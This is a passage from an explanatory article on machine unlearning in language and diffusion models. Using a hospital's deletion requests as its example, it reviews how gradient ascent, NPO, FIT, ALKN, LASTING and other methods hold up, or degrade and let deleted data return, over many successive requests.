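| By Shapley value, recalculated after each batch | 62.7% |

Shapley values are only a rough guide to the best set of deletions, and recalculating them makes the guide much better, so the large drop in the last row does not contradict the theory. A group that knew the whole dataset could have done most of this calculation in advance. A version of the method for individuals, which estimated the values from other images, did less damage than random deletion, probably because the estimates were too noisy.

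Accuracy hardly fell with SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods may resist such requesters better. But a model that stays accurate when a retrained one would not may have kept some of what it was supposed to forget.

These results come from one network and one dataset, and the developer did not try to repair the damage. The hospital could collect new records to replace those it deletes, although records from patients with a rare disorder would be the hardest to replace.

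## How do unlearning methods for large generative models hold up over many requests?

With most unlearning methods, large generative models either lose abilities that their developers wanted to keep or regain deleted data as requests accumulate. Newer methods slow this decline in tests of up to 300 requests, but none comes with a proof that the data are gone. Sharded training can provide that proof for a language model, but only for data that the developer divided into shards before training on them.

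Suppose the hospital also fine-tunes a language model on its doctors' notes so that the model can draft discharge letters. The woman with the blood disorder asks the hospital to remove her notes from this model too, and other patients make similar requests every week.

### How the common methods work

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token. Each training step pushes the token's score up with a force proportional to 1 − p, so the force weakens as the model learns. Gradient ascent pushes the score down instead, so the force grows as the token becomes less likely, from 0.01 when p is 0.99 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. The loss has no upper limit at which gradient ascent would stop.

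Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey the ways in which developers restrain it. Most add training on retained text, so that the total loss is

L = L_f + λL_r.

Here L_f rewards forgetting, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. L_r is either the ordinary loss on retained text or a penalty for predictions that differ from the original model's.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes smaller updates as the model forgets. It multiplies gradient ascent's update by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the deleted text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting. At the start r is 1, so the update is the same as gradient ascent's. With β = 1, it shrinks to 18% of that size when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2% when it is a hundredth as likely. The variant SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model.

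Some developers instead train the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know". Others use task vectors. They train a copy of the model further on the forget set, measure how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the original weights.

### Catastrophic forgetting as a side effect

All these methods train the model on a new objective, so they can cause catastrophic forgetting of everything else. Gradient ascent raises the loss on every token of the deleted text, including ordinary phrases such as "who is the author of". Ren and colleagues report that models keep more of their abilities when the retained text contains sentences of the same form as the deleted text, because training on those sentences lowers the loss on the common phrases again.

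Repeated unlearning requests can destroy a model's general abilities. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, used gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. A single deletion had little effect, but accuracy on both deleted and retained data collapsed within about 25 successive requests. After 300 requests, the model scored 0% on a school mathematics test and 24% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is about what guessing would give. A model that had never seen the deleted data scored 59% and 66%, respectively.

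Milder unlearning can still make a model answer badly when a prompt mentions deleted data. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which a model also failed to answer an ordinary question when researchers put it next to one about deleted data. In another experiment, the deleted data formed a cluster inside the model, far from both the retained data and similar data that the model had never seen. A retrained model should represent the deleted data much like that unseen data. The unlearned model could apparently still detect the deleted material and had been trained to answer badly whenever it appeared. If a doctor mentioned the woman in a prompt about another patient, the hospital's model might write a useless letter.

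Forgetting also makes unlearning harder to measure. Many benchmarks fine-tune a model on new facts and then test whether a method can remove them. Ren and colleagues point out that recently learned facts are prone to catastrophic forgetting, so some of the apparent success may come from the extra training itself.

### Four deletions from a news model

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tested four successive deletions on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC news articles, applying each deletion to the model the previous one produced. They ran one chain of deletions with SimNPO alone and another with SimNPO plus a contrastive term, which pushes the model's internal representations of deleted text away from those of retained text.

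Questions about the retained articles tested how much the model still knew about them. The forgetting score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that has forgotten at least as much as a retrained one.

| After request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO: retained knowledge | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| SimNPO: forgetting | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| With contrastive term: retained knowledge | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
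| With contrastive term: forgetting | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

Between the first and fourth requests, SimNPO lost 37% of its retained knowledge, while the contrastive version lost 3%. But the contrastive version also forgot less with each request. On a score that combines the two measures, they ended close together, at 0.460 for SimNPO and 0.489 for the contrastive version.

A weaker contrastive term did much worse. After one request, the model scored 0.473 on retained knowledge, about the same as with SimNPO alone, but its score fell to 0.103 after three requests and 0.061 after four. A developer who chose the settings by testing a single deletion would not have seen this decline.

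In a separate test with the fictitious authors in TOFU, the stronger term made the model repeat itself when asked about deleted authors. The most frequent four-token sequence made up 47% of an answer on average, compared with 6% without the term. The forgetting score doesn't penalise this, because nonsense also fails to reproduce the deleted answer. Someone who asked the hospital's model about several patients could easily notice which names produced nonsense.

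### Why later deletions do more damage

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, identify two causes of the decline. The damage from each deletion adds up. Each deletion also partly erases data that later requests will cover, especially if those data are similar. When the developer then applies the usual procedure to the partly erased data, it erases too much and damages the rest of the model, which they call cascading degradation.

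Gradient ascent pushes harder on a token as its probability falls, which explains part of the effect. If earlier deletions have lowered a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the next deletion starts with a gradient of magnitude 0.7 on the token's logit instead of 0.1, although less remains to be forgotten.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues deleted five groups of four TOFU authors in turn, using NPO with training on retained text. By the time they reached each later group, the model had already become much less likely to give the right answers about it. They then compared these deletions with separate ones that each started from the original model, adjusting the training so that the model forgot roughly the same amount either way. The successive deletions did more damage, and the gap grew over the sequence.

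They also prove a version of this for logistic regression with gradient ascent. If two datasets have the same labels and their matching records are similar enough, deleting the first dataset increases how much deleting the second changes the model. The increase is at least TC√n, where T is the number of steps, n is the number of records and C is a positive constant that depends on the data. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it shows that the effect can occur even in a very simple model.

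The next table shows how useful Phi-1.5, a small language model, remained after each TOFU deletion. The score combines several tests on data the model should keep. The original model scored 0.524. ALKN is Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method.

| Method | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
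| NPO with retained text | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |

The older methods did this badly even though the researchers halved their learning rate after every deletion to prevent a collapse.

If each request removed 3% of a model's remaining score, the model would lose about 46% of its original score after 20 requests, but real losses may not be this steady. In this experiment, NPO removed 8% of the model's score with the first deletion and 40% of the remaining score with the fifth, so a forecast based on the first deletion would have greatly underestimated the later losses.

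ALKN builds on task vectors. It tries to change different weights for each request, lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier requests changed, and trains less on half-forgotten data. Wuerkaixi and colleagues write that it keeps over 95% of a model's utility, but it kept 87% on Phi-1.5.

Similarity between requests made the damage worse. After three successive deletions of Harry Potter books, models unlearned with NPO scored zero on tests of the knowledge they should have kept. When the researchers alternated between news articles and Harry Potter, the first switch to unrelated text did less harm. The hospital's requests would probably do more damage than unrelated ones, since doctors' notes share much of their vocabulary and layout.

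### Deleted images that return

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also memorise and reproduce individual training images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted 300 celebrity photographs one at a time from a diffusion model. They counted a photograph as forgotten if the model's reconstruction of it scored below 0.7 on a measure of image similarity. They tested each photograph immediately after its deletion and again after all 300 deletions.

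Many photographs that had passed the first test failed the second, although nobody had trained the model on them again. These are the shares that returned after sequences of different lengths, averaged over three runs:

| Method | 50 requests | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 26.2% | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 24.7% | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 3.3% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
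| FU | 0.7% | 3.3% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| SISS | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| LASTING | 0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

In a test straight after deletion, EraseDiff's recovered images resembled the deleted photographs less than any other method's did, but this was misleading because more than half of the photographs came back. ReTrack looked safe for 100 requests but had failed badly by 300.

The results also depended heavily on which photographs the researchers deleted. When they used FU on three different sets of 200, 34% of the photographs in the first set returned, 1% in the second and 13% in the third. A developer who tests a method on one set may therefore learn little about how well it will work on another.

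Kim and colleagues looked for an early sign that a deleted photograph would return. Immediately after each deletion, they searched slightly altered versions of the photograph for one that the model could still denoise easily. Photographs with such a version were more likely to return. The size of the drop in loss distinguished photographs that later returned from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.75, depending on the method. (AUC is the chance that the measure ranks a random returning photograph above a random one that stays forgotten, so guessing would give 0.5.) The measure is therefore useful for spotting groups at risk, but a poor basis for assuring one person that a photograph is gone.

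At every step, the paper's own method, LASTING, searches for the neighbour of the original photograph that is easiest to denoise and deletes that neighbour instead. It took about 16 minutes per photograph, or 80 hours for 300. Its advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. After 30 deletions, 5.9% of the images LASTING had removed came back, compared with 6.9% for ReTrack, but ReTrack left more images forgotten at the end.

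Kim and colleagues show that these weak spots predict reappearance, but not that they cause it. The result matters for deletion even without a full explanation, because if the hospital told a patient that the model had forgotten a photograph, somebody else's request could later make that untrue.

### Methods that report stability

FIT is meant to prevent a collapse in three ways. It skips parts of a request that repeat earlier requests, selects a gentler or harsher unlearning method for each request, and updates only the quarter of the model's layers that matter most for the deleted text. Xu, Du and colleagues tested it on invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. They compared each unlearned model with one trained only on the retained texts. A score of 1 means the two perform equally, and the score falls if the unlearned model does better or worse.

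The results for Llama-3-8B, with the forgetting score first and the score on retained data second, were:

| Requests | FIT | ALKN |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| 120 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| 180 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| 240 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.62 |

FIT's performance had already dropped a good deal by 120 requests, then stayed roughly stable. ALKN had looked steady over five deletions but kept declining over the longer sequence. A rival method's developers ran these tests, but the results show that a short sequence is weak evidence of how a method will perform over many requests. On the larger Qwen3-14B, FIT's final scores were 0.89 for forgetting and 0.78 for retained data.

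FIT's effect on general abilities was small. After 300 requests, Llama-3-8B scored 65.6% on MMLU and 57.0% on school mathematics, compared with 66.0% and 58.8% for the model that had never seen the deleted texts. General tests like these would not detect most of the damage to the retained data.

Skipping repeated text also creates a problem for deletion. The hospital might receive a request from a patient whose notes closely resemble an earlier patient's. FIT would drop passages whose removal barely changes the loss on that request, so it would never directly unlearn some of the text the patient wanted removed. The developers report that the filter keeps names and other sensitive details, but they have only shown this in tests.

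*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is designed to remove only what the deleted text adds to the retained text, leaving alone whatever both support. The method penalises the difference between the model's average predictions on the retained text alone and on the retained and deleted text together.

In one experiment, researchers deleted sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron in turn from a 774-million-parameter model trained on a Harry Potter book. Accuracy on the Hermione sentences stayed low, at 16.2% after the first deletion and 13.4% after the third, while accuracy on retained sentences stayed at about 60%. With a form of gradient ascent that penalises drift on retained text, accuracy on the Hermione sentences rose from 4.7% to 9.6%, so some of what the model had forgotten may have returned.

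General language ability was less stable. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.5 to 38.5 with Forgetting-MarI. With the gradient ascent variant, it rose from 33.7 to 34 billion, at which point the model no longer worked. Forgetting-MarI clearly did better, but three deletions on a small model are weak evidence of how it would handle hundreds on a large one. A second experiment, with a model of about a billion parameters, also stopped at three deletions.

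### What the proofs cover

Forgetting-MarI has a theorem about attacks that use a model's confidence. Let S(u,u) be the model's average loss on a deleted text u when it reads u, and S(u,r) its average loss on the same tokens when it reads a retained text r instead. Then

|S(u,u) − S(u,r)| ≤ (2√2 / (γ(1 − α))) √I.

Here I is the quantity the method penalises, α is the share of retained text in the mixture, and γ is the lowest probability the model gives any token of u in either case. A small gap means the model is hardly more confident about the deleted text in its own context than in the context of retained text.

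The limit is useful only if I is extremely small. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, I has to be below about 0.00000003 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. Rare words make γ smaller and the requirement stricter, which would matter for notes about a rare disorder. The theorem also doesn't compare the model with a retrained one, so it doesn't guarantee (ε, δ)-unlearning or rule out other attacks.

The other methods have even narrower theoretical support. Tang and Khanna prove that, under a stated condition, one contrastive step moves a deleted example's representation away from those of retained examples. The condition held for 94% of the updates they checked, and they offer the proof only as motivation. ALKN comes with a proof that task vectors converge in logistic regression, where gradient ascent doesn't. Xu, Du and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why switching methods should stabilise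 training. LASTING is supported only by tests. Ren and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no theoretical framework guaranteed removal from large language models, and none of these results provides one.

### Batches, fresh starts and filters

The hospital could reduce the damage by processing requests once a month, which would mean 12 updates a year instead of 52. If each update removed 3% of the model's remaining ability, the model would keep 69% of its original ability after a year instead of 21%. This assumes that deleting a month's worth of notes does no more harm than deleting one patient's, which is probably too optimistic. Batching also doesn't change the method, so if gradient ascent only hides one patient's notes, it will only hide a batch of them too.

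Another option is to go back to the original model each time and unlearn everything that anyone has ever asked the hospital to delete. Wuerkaixi and colleagues tried this with TOFU and found that the model deteriorated only mildly as requests accumulated, much less than when deletions were made one after another. But they consider it unrealistic. The hospital would have to keep the original model and all the notes it was asked to delete, which defeats much of the purpose of deleting them.

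A filter outside the weights avoids cumulative damage to the model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that change only the model's inputs or outputs. The hospital could, for instance, detect questions about the woman and tell the model not to answer. This suppresses the information without removing it from the weights, so anyone who obtained the weights could bypass the filter.

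Detectors can also get worse as requests accumulate. A method called O³ leaves the original weights unchanged and combines small added components with a detector for deleted topics. When Xu, Du and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B, its forgetting score fell from 0.93 after 60 requests to 0.64 after 300, and its score on retained data fell from 0.90 to 0.63.

To remove the notes, the hospital could go back to the original base model and fine-tune it on the remaining notes. Doing this for every request could take a lot of computation. Qiu and colleagues describe a version of SISA that needs less, in which the developer freezes the base model and trains only small added components on the shards. As with SISA, later requests can't bring the deleted notes back, but the guarantee doesn't cover adaptive requests.

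The hospital would have to set this up before it first trained on the notes. The guarantee would also cover only the notes, not anything about the woman in the base model's original training data.
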